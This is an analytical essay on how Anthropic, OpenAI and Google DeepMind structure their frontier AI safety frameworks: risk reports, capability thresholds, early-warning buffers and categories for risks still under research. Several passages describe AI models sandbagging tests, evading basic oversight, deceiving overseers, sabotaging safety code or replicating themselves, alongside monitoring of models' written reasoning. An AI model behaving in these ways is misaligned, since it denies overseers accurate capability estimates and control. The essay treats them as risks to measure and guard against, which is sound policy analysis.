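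Capabilities and safeguards thus share one document again, as they did on OpenAI's scorecard, but the method of assessment differs. The scorecard's second grade came from repeating the same tests, whereas a Risk Report sets out an argument in which evidence about capabilities and evidence about safeguards support different steps. By July 2026, the RSP mentioned the separate capability and safeguards reports only in its change log, under the additions of October 2024.

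As GovAI points out, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to find that a model had reached a higher threshold, because that finding could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. The merger removes this incentive. A Risk Report is less all-or-nothing, so staff can write that a risk has grown without first settling whether the model has crossed a threshold.

With the move to Risk Reports, the policy also lost its requirement for a named document, with set contents, before a deployment decision. Anthropic previously had to complete a Capability Report before deploying a model that required full testing, and the board and trust received it before the company went ahead. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on a schedule rather than with each release, and its executives share them with the board and trust after approving them. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployment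 decisions, and when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of how that changes the risks.

The first two Risk Reports are much fuller than the summaries Anthropic had previously promised. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophe considering both its models' capabilities and its safeguards. That report has more than 100 pages, and one appendix is entirely redacted. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has 186 pages. Its chapter on misaligned models consists of numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and others concern how likely Anthropic's safeguards are to stop different kinds of harm. There is also a section on the limits of the argument, and Anthropic's own model, Claude, reviews the assessment.

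The extra detail has given critics more to assess. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of the exercise but changed his mind because Anthropic had voluntarily revealed a good deal that was new, some of it alarming. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), one of the external reviews of the August report, agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider could hardly have made so specific an objection to a short summary.

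Anthropic has slightly narrowed access to the report within the company. Under RSP 3.0, it promised the final, unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance. Since July 2026, under RSP 3.4, it has had to give the full text to at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. In the same revision, it committed to disclosing every redaction in the public version and said it would aim to give a brief reason for each.

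OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not appear to have copied Anthropic's Risk Reports. In March 2026, GovAI wrote that no other frontier AI company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed, and hoped that others would follow. Four months later, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 still covered one family of models at the time of release. The Gemini 3 Pro report likewise covers a single model.

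If either company starts to publish something similar, it will be harder to trace to Anthropic than the 2025 footnote was. GovAI notes that the information in Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what developers are expected to report under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic was the first to publish such a document under its safety framework, but its competitors now have a legal reason to gather much of the same material.

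## Capability thresholds tied to required safeguards

The reports on capabilities and safeguards only make sense if a company has already decided which abilities are dangerous and what protections each one requires. The three developers structured those decisions differently in 2023 and 2024, but by April 2025 their approaches looked much alike.

### Three starting designs

In RSP 1.0, Anthropic assigned each model as a whole to an AI Safety Level (ASL), on a scale loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program or a language model from 2018. ASL-2 covered the leading models at the time, including Claude 2. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed early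 signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks.

Either ability triggered all the ASL-3 requirements. A model that passed the replication tasks but knew little biology would still have needed dozens of hours of weapons testing by world-class experts before release. Anthropic also had to define ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model, and the same rule applied at each higher level. It acknowledged that this was a weakness in the analogy with biosafety levels, because the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that exist, while the higher ASLs were for systems that nobody had built.

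The scorecard in OpenAI's beta framework gave models separate grades, from Low to Critical, for cybersecurity, persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI kept the grades separate because a model's abilities do not necessarily improve at the same rate, and because it wanted to tailor its responses and avoid "broader, more disruptive actions". But a given grade carried the same rules on security and release in every category.

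Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) 1.0, published in May 2024, had seven Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) across four areas, including two CCLs in biology. It put safeguards on separate scales, with five levels of security and four of deployment protections, so a CCL could call for very strong security and light restrictions on use, or the reverse. However, the company had not yet decided which levels each CCL would require and left that to later versions.

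### How the designs converged

In October 2024, Anthropic's RSP 2.0 replaced the single scale of safety levels with a separate Capability Threshold for each dangerous ability, each with its own Required Safeguards. "ASL" now referred only to safeguards. Reaching the CBRN threshold required the ASL-3 standards for both security and deployment, while reaching the threshold for automating AI research required at least the ASL-3 security standard. A model could therefore need ASL-3 security while its deployment safeguards stayed at ASL-2.

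The new meaning of ASL was a smaller change than it seems. In a footnote to RSP 1.0, Anthropic had already written that the term primarily meant a set of safety measures, and that "ASL-3 model" was shorthand for a model that needed them. In 2026, GovAI likewise described the original ASLs as the required mitigations. The practical change was that a single ability no longer triggered every safeguard at the next level.

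Anthropic was, in effect, moving toward its rivals' design. OpenAI had been grading dangers separately for ten months, and Google DeepMind had published separate thresholds five months earlier. Anthropic also renamed its 2023 "containment measures" a "Security Standard", so its two kinds of safeguards now had the labels Google DeepMind used, security and deployment. It let the two vary independently, as Google DeepMind's scales did. Anthropic said that conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum were one influence on which capabilities it prioritised.

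In the changelog, Anthropic gives a different reason and does not mention competitors. It says the change allows "more targeted application of safeguards based on specific capabilities, rather than broad model categories". For example, the changelog says Anthropic had decided that the replication abilities it first worried about did not require ASL-3 safeguards at that level, and it turned that threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. After a year of using the ASL system, Anthropic thus had its own reason to separate the thresholds. RSP 1.0 also already contained the phrase "capability thresholds" and described containment at ASL-3 as mainly a matter of security, so Anthropic did not need to take either term from Google DeepMind. Anthropic may still have borrowed from Google DeepMind, but the dates and two ordinary labels are weak evidence that it did.

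Anthropic went further in March 2025, when RSP 2.1 dropped the promise to define each level before training models at the level below. It explained that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That is an objection to using numbered levels at all, although threshold names such as "CBRN-3" kept the numbers. In RSP 3.4, Anthropic uses ASLs only to describe safeguards it already has in place. For future models, it considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and recommends that developers make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

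In February 2025, less than four months after RSP 2.0, Google DeepMind added the missing link between its thresholds and safeguards. FSF 2.0 recommended a security level for each misuse CCL. It also replaced the scale of deployment protections with a single procedure for all misuse CCLs, in which staff develop safeguards and a governance body reviews the case for them. Google DeepMind had announced in May 2024 that it would match thresholds to safeguards, so it cannot have got that idea from RSP 2.0, though it could have learned from Anthropic's version.

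OpenAI followed in April 2025, when it dropped the Low and Medium levels and listed specific safeguards for each remaining threshold. It said the lower levels had played no part in the work, but this explanation is incomplete. Medium had been the highest risk level at which OpenAI could release a model with safeguards in place, so it no longer had a use once the company stopped grading models with their safeguards. OpenAI therefore had an internal reason for the change, as Anthropic did.

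However, the new table resembles Anthropic's. OpenAI requires both security and protection against misuse for a model that is High in biology, but only security for one that is High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic had made the same distinction six months earlier. OpenAI may have borrowed it, and its staff clearly knew the RSP. The distinction could also follow from the danger itself, since someone who stole a model that speeds up AI research could use it to build more capable ones.

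A shared template explains the frameworks' core sequence of capability levels, tests and planned mitigations. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both thank METR for its help. The template does not specify whether to rank whole models or each danger separately. Of the three developers, OpenAI was the first to publish separate levels for each danger, and Anthropic was the first to publish thresholds with their own required safeguards. No developer credits another for either step, and each had practical reasons to take these steps, so the order of publication supports no stronger conclusion than mutual influence.

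The designs have since diverged slightly. Google DeepMind added a lower tier, called Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), a year after OpenAI removed its own. Unlike OpenAI's old Medium grade, which triggered no further work, a TCL requires Google DeepMind to assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches it, though not to write a safety case.

### The biological weapons thresholds

All three companies have a threshold for models that help relatively ordinary people make weapons. Each company's wording covers who gets the help, how much they get, what they can do with it, and what the company compares the help with.

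| | Anthropic, RSP 2.0 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (High) | Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 (CCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
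| Result | They create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them | They create known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Compared with | Online resources of 2023 | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

Anthropic and OpenAI describe the attacker by education, while Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources. A virologist with little money, for example, fits only Google DeepMind's description. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic assumes that attackers start without specialised expertise but have funding and up to a year to work.

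The main text of Anthropic's RSP 2.0 described people who "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the appendix described "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Under the appendix's "or", substantial help with a single step could be enough to meet the threshold. RSP 3.4 keeps the main text's "and" and limits the threshold to chemical and biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages", a condition that the 2024 wording lacked.

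The choice of baseline determines how much of an attacker's success the company attributes to the model. If a developer always compared its new model with the best one already on the market, each release might add only a little, and a series of small steps could make models across the industry dangerous without any one of them crossing the threshold. Anthropic addressed this in 2023 by measuring misuse against a baseline of search engines and textbooks, and by excluding other companies' language models from that baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom".

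RSP 2.0 uses 2023 as its comparison year, which is slightly awkward because people were already using chatbots by then and Anthropic did not specify whether "online resources" included them. OpenAI largely avoids the problem by using 2021, and Google DeepMind by excluding generative AI. If OpenAI had copied Anthropic's baseline, it would probably have kept the year. OpenAI also uses 2021 in one of its five criteria for tracking a danger, which Meta's framework partly informed, so Meta may have influenced this part of the threshold more than Anthropic did.

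The wording of some thresholds is better evidence of borrowing. In December 2023, OpenAI rated a model High if it "enables an expert to develop a novel threat vector", or if it helped people with basic training create a CBRN threat. Five months later, Google DeepMind set one CCL for helping a non-expert develop known biological threats and another for "enabling an expert (i.e. PhD or above) to develop novel biothreats". Both frameworks separate experts from less skilled attackers in similar language, and Google DeepMind listed OpenAI's framework among its references. I'd be wary of treating this as proof, however, because anyone who studies bioweapons would naturally distinguish amateurs using known agents from experts developing new ones.

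The three companies also handled the pairing differently. By February 2025, Google DeepMind had merged its two biological CCLs into one about a "low-resourced actor" who could cause a mass casualty event. Anthropic instead added a second weapons threshold in March 2025. That threshold concerned state programmes, but by 2026 Anthropic was distinguishing novel weapons from non-novel ones, much as OpenAI had done.

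OpenAI may in turn have taken a phrase from Anthropic. Its beta referred to "basic training in a relevant field", with an introductory undergraduate biology course as the example. Anthropic wrote "basic technical backgrounds" in October 2024, and OpenAI's next version used "a basic relevant technical background". OpenAI had already used "basic" and "relevant", so it may have borrowed only "technical background". Two common words would be weak evidence on their own, but OpenAI cited Anthropic's RSP elsewhere in the same document. Google DeepMind's current wording does not closely match either company's threshold.

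OpenAI's revision also changed which models count as most dangerous, a change it did not borrow from another company. The beta rated a model Critical if it let anyone create a known CBRN threat, and OpenAI could not develop such a model further until safeguards reduced the risk. Version 2 rates such a model High instead if the threat is biological or chemical. The beta also rated a model High if it helped an expert develop even a weak new threat, because OpenAI saw this as an early sign of catastrophic threats. Version 2 covers new threats only at Critical, and a threat developed by an expert must be "highly dangerous" to qualify. A model that helps experts develop weaker new threats may now cross neither threshold.

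### One model under three frameworks

A model would cross all three companies' thresholds if it guided biology graduates on modest budgets through making and releasing a known pathogen that could kill thousands of people, and if almost none of them could have done so with the tools of 2021 or 2023. The companies' obligations would differ, however.

OpenAI could not release the model outside the company until its security controls and misuse safeguards met its High standard. Google DeepMind would need an approved safety case before external release. It also recommends a security level, but can accept a lower one if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models to the same degree. Under RSP 2.0, Anthropic would have had to show that it met the ASL-3 standards before deployment. Under RSP 3.4, Anthropic plans to maintain protections at least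 as strong as ASL-3. It also expects to meet the stricter recommendations it makes for the industry, but does not guarantee that it will.

Changing one fact about the model at a time shows where the thresholds themselves diverge.

| Change to the imagined model | Anthropic, RSP 3.4 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | Google DeepMind, FSF 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pathogen could kill about 200 people | Probably not crossed | High, on the wording of the threshold | Probably the TCL only |
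| The model helps people make the pathogen but not release it | Not crossed, on a strict reading | High | Depends on the added expected harm |
| Only people with a doctorate in the field benefit | Not crossed | Not High | CCL possible if they have few resources |
| The model adds a lot to the tools of 2021 but little to those of 2023 | Unclear; probably not crossed under RSP 2.0 | High | CCL likely |

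With the less lethal pathogen, Anthropic's condition about catastrophic damage would probably exclude the model. OpenAI's High threshold has no such condition. Its advisory group could object that 200 deaths fall far short of the "thousands" in the framework's definition of severe harm, but under a cautious reading the model would need full High safeguards. Google DeepMind gives no figure for severe harm. If it considered 200 deaths significant but not severe, it would have to assess and reduce the risk before release but would not need a safety case.

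Google DeepMind's use of expected harm, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, makes the second case harder to judge. Suppose an attack would kill 10,000 people, and help with production alone raises an attempt's chance of success from one in 1,000 to three in 1,000. The expected number of deaths per attempt rises from 10 to 30, even though nearly every attempt still fails. Google DeepMind does not specify how large an increase is needed to reach the CCL. OpenAI and Anthropic are equally unspecific about "meaningful" and "significantly", so the outcome for a model near a threshold would depend heavily on who judged it.

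## Early-warning tests and safety margins

Strong security and misuse filters take time to build, so they will probably be late if a developer notices a dangerous ability only once a model has it. Developers therefore use early-warning tests, which should trigger before a model reaches a capability threshold. The threshold describes the dangerous ability itself, such as helping a biology graduate make a weapon. The test measures something easier or has a lower pass mark, so a model that passes should be close to the threshold but still below it. The distance between the two is the safety buffer, which must be sized according to how much a model can improve before the next test.

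### Origins of the idea

In May 2023, four months before the first framework, Shevlane and colleagues recommended looking for "early warning signs" in weaker models before a large training run. Developers could test earlier models and small experimental ones, forecast the planned model's abilities, and then test it at regular intervals during training. The paper also recommended tests of widely varying difficulty, so that researchers could see a model approaching a danger threshold. It gave no figures for the testing intervals or for a safety buffer. The paper pointed out that some abilities appear only at a larger scale. Weaker models give no sign of these abilities, and no buffer fully solves that problem.

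Anthropic was the first to put such tests into a safety framework, in RSP 1.0. It called them "warning signs" and wanted them to be conservative. For autonomy, it listed five sample tasks that a human expert could finish in roughly two to eight hours, such as adding a feature to a piece of web software. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that developers could easily improve on a 10% success rate. The test triggered if the model passed at least half the tasks, so three successes in fifty attempts, each on a different task, could be enough.

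Anthropic chose the 50% mark to create a buffer but also used it to define an ASL-3 model. A model that triggered this test was therefore already at ASL-3, so the test could not warn that a model was approaching that level. It could only warn of a greater danger, a model that survives and copies itself in the real world.

OpenAI initially used "early warnings" to mean forecasts. Its beta framework assigned the Preparedness team to study how dangerous abilities grow with scale and to alert leadership. The framework also required some safeguards if OpenAI reached a High risk grade or expected to reach one.

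A month later, OpenAI published its own test in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), presenting it as a possible "tripwire" that would signal a need for caution and further testing. The participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. The experts in that half got a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

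GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score on a ten-point scale by 0.88 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least eight, which it treated as a threshold for increased concern. That number rose with GPT-4 on almost every task, but these increases were not statistically significant either.

These results offer only weak reassurance. Each comparison involved about 25 people with the model and 25 without, and OpenAI acknowledged that a study of this size could detect only very large effects, whereas an early-warning test needs to detect small ones. The company also said researchers did not yet know how large an improvement would be meaningful, so it had no well-founded threshold for issuing a warning.

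In May 2024, Google DeepMind tied the test explicitly to the testing schedule by defining "early warning evaluations" as tests with a pass condition that flags when a model might reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next round. The name came from the company's own earlier work. The framework links to *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), the post that introduced the May 2023 paper, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company had worked on such systems for over a year.

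The paper is the most likely source of the general idea for all three developers, since staff from all three helped write it. The title OpenAI used in January 2024 closely resembles that of Shevlane's post, but by then "early warning" was also an ordinary way to describe the aim.

### How much room the buffers left

Under RSP 1.0, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute. As a safety buffer, it aimed to design tests that triggered at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

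Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the test triggers at 100. A model tested at 99 units narrowly avoids triggering it, and training continues. The next test comes at four times that amount, or 396 units, and this time it triggers. The model is then at about 4/6, or two thirds, of the dangerous level, and its effective compute can still grow by half before it gets there. (Two thirds refers to effective compute. It does not mean that the model is two thirds as dangerous.)

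Anthropic made the buffer larger than the testing interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests. The extra room is not large. In 2024, Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute at the frontier had been growing about 35-fold a year. At that average pace, a 50% increase takes about six weeks, and Anthropic wanted to finish a full round of testing within about a month.

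The other two developers chose different intervals. In its beta framework, OpenAI promised to test as often as necessary to catch any non-trivial change, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough occurred. It did not state a buffer, so the OpenAI row below uses Anthropic's. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and stated a sixfold buffer.

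| Framework | Testing interval | Buffer | Position at the next test after a narrow miss | Further growth before the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, RSP 1.0 | 4x | 6x | 4/6, or 67% | 1.5x |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 2x | 6x (assumed) | 2/6, or 33% | 3x |
| Google DeepMind, FSF 1.0 | 6x | 6x | 6/6, or 100% | None |

OpenAI's row looks safest only because of the assumption that its tests trigger below the dangerous level. If they had triggered exactly at that level, a model that narrowly avoided triggering them could have reached almost twice that level by the next round of tests. Frequent testing limits how far a model can overshoot, but it gives early warning only if there is also a buffer between the trigger and the dangerous level. OpenAI relied on forecasts for that lead time.

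In the worst case that Google DeepMind's figures allow, a model that narrowly missed the trigger would be tested again just as it reached the CCL, with no time left to run the tests or add safeguards. The company wrote that it would be confident of a model passing the tests before coming within a factor of six of the CCL. A test that triggered earlier would leave some margin, but the stated figures do not guarantee one.

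Besides increasing training compute, developers can improve a model by fine-tuning it after it is finished or giving it better tools, so both Anthropic and Google DeepMind added a three-month rule for such changes. In 2024, Anthropic informally estimated that these improvements were equivalent to a threefold increase in effective compute per year, or about 1.3x over three months.

If a model gained nearly the full amount from both sources between tests, Anthropic's worst case would rise from 4x to about 5.3x, still inside the sixfold buffer. Google DeepMind's worst case, which already uses the whole buffer at 6x, would rise to about 7.9x, and the model would be roughly a third past the CCL at its next test. These figures are rough estimates.

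The numbers are also evidence of borrowing, because nothing about the problem requires a factor of six or a period of three months. Eight months after Anthropic, Google DeepMind used both numbers, the same unit and the same phrase, "safety buffer", and it listed Anthropic's policy among its references. It probably took these details from RSP 1.0. The main alternative is that METR, which advised both companies, suggested the same figures to each. OpenAI's doubling is harder to trace. Anthropic had mentioned a 2x interval as a possibility for more dangerous models, but two is an obvious number that OpenAI could have chosen independently.

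### Why fixed numbers gave way to judgement

In October 2024, Anthropic kept the 4x interval but dropped the sixfold buffer and extended the three-month rule to six months. It had found that testing every three months made teams prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. It also said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be.

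That second reason also undermines the original calculation in RSP 1.0. The arithmetic was sound, but placing a test at a sixth of the dangerous level depends on how much effective compute the dangerous ability requires, and staff had to guess that amount before any model had the ability.

The longer interval would also have been hard to combine with the old buffer. Six months of later improvements are worth about 1.7x by the same informal estimate. Combined with a fourfold increase in training compute, that makes about 6.9x, which is more than the buffer allowed.

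The Capability Report's argument that a model was far enough from each threshold replaced a fixed distance. If a model fell just short of a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer was allowed but not required to limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. Without that limit, a fourfold increase from just below the threshold would take the model to nearly four times the dangerous level.

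Anthropic's rule on unclear evidence provided some of the same protection as the buffer, since it required safeguards before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous. The size of this margin depends on how readily staff judge the evidence to be unclear, which is harder for outsiders to check than the buffer's factor of six.

Anthropic kept one concrete early-warning test, for its threshold on automating AI research. Before testing whether a model could replace a junior researcher, staff could check whether it could do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If it could not, Anthropic considered the harder ability ruled out. If it could, the company would test for the full threshold and specify the safeguards in more detail. Anthropic also aimed to have ASL-3 security fully or nearly in place by the time a model could do these tasks.

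The task length came from RSP 1.0, but this checkpoint separates the test from the threshold more clearly than the original policy did.

OpenAI's indicative thresholds of April 2025 are preset scores on its automated tests. When a model reaches one, the Safety Advisory Group begins a review. The thresholds give early warning only if OpenAI sets them low enough that the review begins before the model has the dangerous ability.

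OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, but the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the whole point of the tests is to establish an upper bound. The objection is right when it comes to setting a safety margin, because knowing the least a model can do does not tell OpenAI how much more it might be able to do. However hard its testers push a model, OpenAI still needs to allow for methods they have missed.

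Google DeepMind now uses alert thresholds set "marginally earlier" than the CCLs. In FSF 3.1, it says these thresholds may draw on expert assessments and other information as well as test results. It no longer defines its testing interval as a multiple of effective compute. It fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company, and repeats the assessment for later versions if they have become capable enough to undermine the earlier safety case. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

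This approach avoids the false precision of the 6x rule and can account for improvements that effective compute doesn't measure. It also gives Google DeepMind more discretion over what happens after an alert. If staff decide the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, they may reset the alert threshold.

RSP 1.0 also let Anthropic correct a false alarm, but on stricter terms. If a test triggered and the next level's security was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training. If staff then found that the test had been too cautious, they could write a new one, but training could not resume until Anthropic had updated its public policy with the board's approval. Outsiders would therefore have learned that the test had changed.

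### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in April 2026. They resemble alert thresholds because a model will often reach them before a CCL, but the review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that they are capability thresholds in their own right. An alert threshold indicates that a model may soon be able to contribute to severe harm, whereas a model at a TCL may already be able to contribute to significant harm, even if it never approaches a CCL.

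One TCL covers the same weapons and attackers as Google DeepMind's CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The review objects that Google DeepMind does not explain what separates significant harm from severe harm, so staff could find it hard to decide whether a model needs a safety case.

The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn about its surroundings and get around basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" it significantly undermining human control. This level replaced the exploratory levels for deceptive models in earlier versions. Once a model reaches it, the company periodically assesses the risk, including from high-risk internal uses such as automating AI research. If the risk is too high, the company adds safeguards, such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

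This TCL could apply before there is clear evidence of danger because its definition depends on what the company cannot rule out. But according to the review, the wording is vague and it is unclear which tests would show that a model has reached the level. Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have tendencies that would make it act against human control.

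The new levels alert Google DeepMind to some risks earlier, but the company has not said how much warning it will get before a model reaches a TCL. Its early-warning evaluations measure how close a model is to both TCLs and CCLs, yet it defines alert thresholds only for CCLs.

Both other frameworks contain partial precedents. OpenAI's beta had a Medium grade, which in this area meant helping existing experts create a known weapon. OpenAI graded models by the kind of help they gave and who could use it, whereas Google DeepMind's weapons TCL differs from its CCL only in the scale of harm. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* accepts that one could call the Low and Medium grades non-functional, but argues that they helped people compare models on a scale from no danger to Critical.

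Anthropic's software checkpoint is closer to the stealth TCL. Both concern an ability that may precede loss of control, and both lead to more work before a model reaches the most dangerous level. Anthropic also mentioned autonomous replication as one of the later risks its checkpoint might reveal. But the two levels measure different skills, and the similarity is too general to suggest copying.

Neither precedent is a separate tier for smaller harms. That tier seems to be Google DeepMind's own idea, though the law may have encouraged it. Legal requirements cover much smaller disasters than OpenAI's main framework does. Anthropic and OpenAI address these requirements in separate documents, but Google DeepMind kept a single framework, which lists Anthropic's document on California's SB 53 among its references. A lower tier would let Google DeepMind address smaller disasters without widening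 the CCLs. The company has not given this as its reason, so the legal explanation is a guess.

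## Categories for risks still under research

Early-warning tests are useful only if a developer can describe a dangerous ability and measure how close a model is to having it. For some risks, nobody can do that well yet. A developer can still name such a risk in its framework and promise to study it, without attaching a binding threshold or safeguard. All three developers have done this, but their commitments differ greatly.

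### How the provisional categories appeared

OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 had a process for finding "unknown unknowns". OpenAI wrote that its list of four risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive", and told its Preparedness team to look for missing ones, partly by following misuse of its models and new research. If the team found one, it had to draft a change to the framework, summarise the evidence for and against, and send the proposal to the Safety Advisory Group, after which leadership made the decision.

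This process covered only risks that OpenAI had not yet identified. The four categories already listed each had a full scale of grades with rules attached, although OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative".

Anthropic was the first of the three to name a risk in its framework and leave the threshold open. In RSP 2.0 (October 2024), it promised to keep a list of capabilities that needed "significant investigation" and might require stronger safeguards. The only entry was cyber operations, meaning the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. Anthropic did not set a threshold because evidence might show that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, for example if the same skills also helped defenders.

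Anthropic was still treating cyberattacks as an unsettled risk, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had thresholds for them by then. It left persuasion off even its list of risks still under research, saying that the capability was not yet well enough understood.

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added two levels for instrumental reasoning, roughly a model's ability to work out which steps would serve a goal. At Level 1, a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. As a safeguard, the company proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At Level 2, that monitoring is no longer enough, and the company listed the response as "future work".

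OpenAI created its Research Categories ten weeks later. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* named five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction
- sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests
- autonomous replication and adaptation, in which a model survives, copies itself and acquires resources
- undermining safeguards, for instance by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code
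- nuclear and radiological threats

A capability could qualify if OpenAI could not yet measure it rigorously, or if it was not directly dangerous but could weaken the safeguards against other risks.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind used the word "exploratory" for two different arrangements. One was a threshold for harmful manipulation, added in FSF 3.0. Google DeepMind still recommended a security level for it and required the same safety case as for other kinds of misuse. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reported that the company had also developed new tests for manipulation, some with human participants.

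Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels became less binding over seven months of further study. In February, the company had called monitoring an effective safeguard at Level 1 and outlined how developers should test the monitor and argue in a safety case that it worked. In September, it dropped the outline and called monitoring "one possible mitigation". It also called the levels "illustrative only" and gave no criteria for deciding whether their risk was acceptable. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the new version, it described the earlier levels as exploratory too, although in February it had called them an "initial approach".

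The table compares the duties in each arrangement as first published.

| Arrangement | Study | Testing | Publication | Trigger for safeguards | Route to full status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's search for unknown risks, December 2023 | Follow research and misuse | None specified | None specified | None | Team proposes a category; leadership decides |
| Anthropic's investigation list, October 2024 | Consult cyber experts | Before or after deployment | Updates about every six months, as a hope | None; Anthropic considers limited access or phased release | Threshold in a later version |
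| Google DeepMind's instrumental reasoning levels, February 2025 | Research on models that evade monitoring | Regular checks for nearness to a level | None specific to these levels | Monitoring "may be applied" at Level 1 | None specified |
| OpenAI's Research Categories, April 2025 | Develop threat models | Develop rigorous tests | Summaries "where feasible" | Varies by category | Safety Advisory Group reviews findings periodically |
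| Google DeepMind's harmful manipulation level, September 2025 | Further research | Same early-warning tests as other misuse | None specific to this level | Safety case and recommended security level | Already a CCL, but open to substantial change |

### Research Categories that affect other decisions

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI lists a "potential response" to each Research Category. Some of these responses would change how OpenAI treats a model in its Tracked Categories, although the word "potential" makes them sound optional.

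The clearest case is sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI would either find a testing method that overcomes this or use a conservative upper bound on the model's true score. Suppose a model scores 45% on a biology test with an indicative threshold of 60%. If staff discover that it is sandbagging and estimate that its true score could be as high as 70%, OpenAI would use 70%. The model would then cross the threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group could find that it has High capability and needs stronger safeguards. Elsewhere OpenAI treats test results as a lower bound, so this entry is stricter than its usual practice.

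Long-range autonomy can also add a requirement. Its entry calls for a safeguards report on misalignment if a model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment, but that is true only of the Tracked Categories taken alone. A model that is High in biology, for example, would normally need only security and protection against misuse. If it could also carry out an attack over many steps without human direction, OpenAI would have to consider what the model might do on its own.

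The same category can also reduce what OpenAI has to do. OpenAI can meet the standard for misalignment safeguards by showing, through tests of long-range autonomy, that the model cannot carry out the harm by itself. This approach relies heavily on those tests, even though OpenAI made long-range autonomy a Research Category because the threat model for it was immature. OpenAI also set no threshold for the ability, so outsiders cannot tell when the extra report becomes necessary.

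The entry on undermining safeguards is similar. If OpenAI finds that a High or Critical model can sabotage its protections, or tends to, the argument that those protections are sufficient must still hold.

### Did OpenAI take the idea from a competitor?

The timing would have allowed borrowing. Anthropic's list also had much the same purpose, which was to study a risk now in order to set a threshold later.

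However, OpenAI credits nobody for this tier. The omission means slightly more than usual, because OpenAI credited Anthropic and Meta for other elements a few pages away.

The contents also differ. Anthropic's only entry was cyber operations, which OpenAI already tracked with full thresholds. Google DeepMind's levels overlap with OpenAI's category for undermining safeguards, since both concern models that evade oversight. But Google DeepMind defined two successive levels of ability, while OpenAI wrote one broad category that also covers a model's tendency to act this way. I see no distinctive phrase in both texts.

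OpenAI had its own reasons to create the tier. Version 2 introduced five criteria for tracking a risk, and some of the beta's risks failed them, so OpenAI had to drop those risks or find another place for them. The criteria were partly based on Meta's framework, so Meta may have contributed to the new tier indirectly. OpenAI's search for unknown risks was also a precedent, because OpenAI already used the Safety Advisory Group there to bring new dangers into the framework. It therefore seems more likely that OpenAI came up with the tier independently than that it borrowed the idea.

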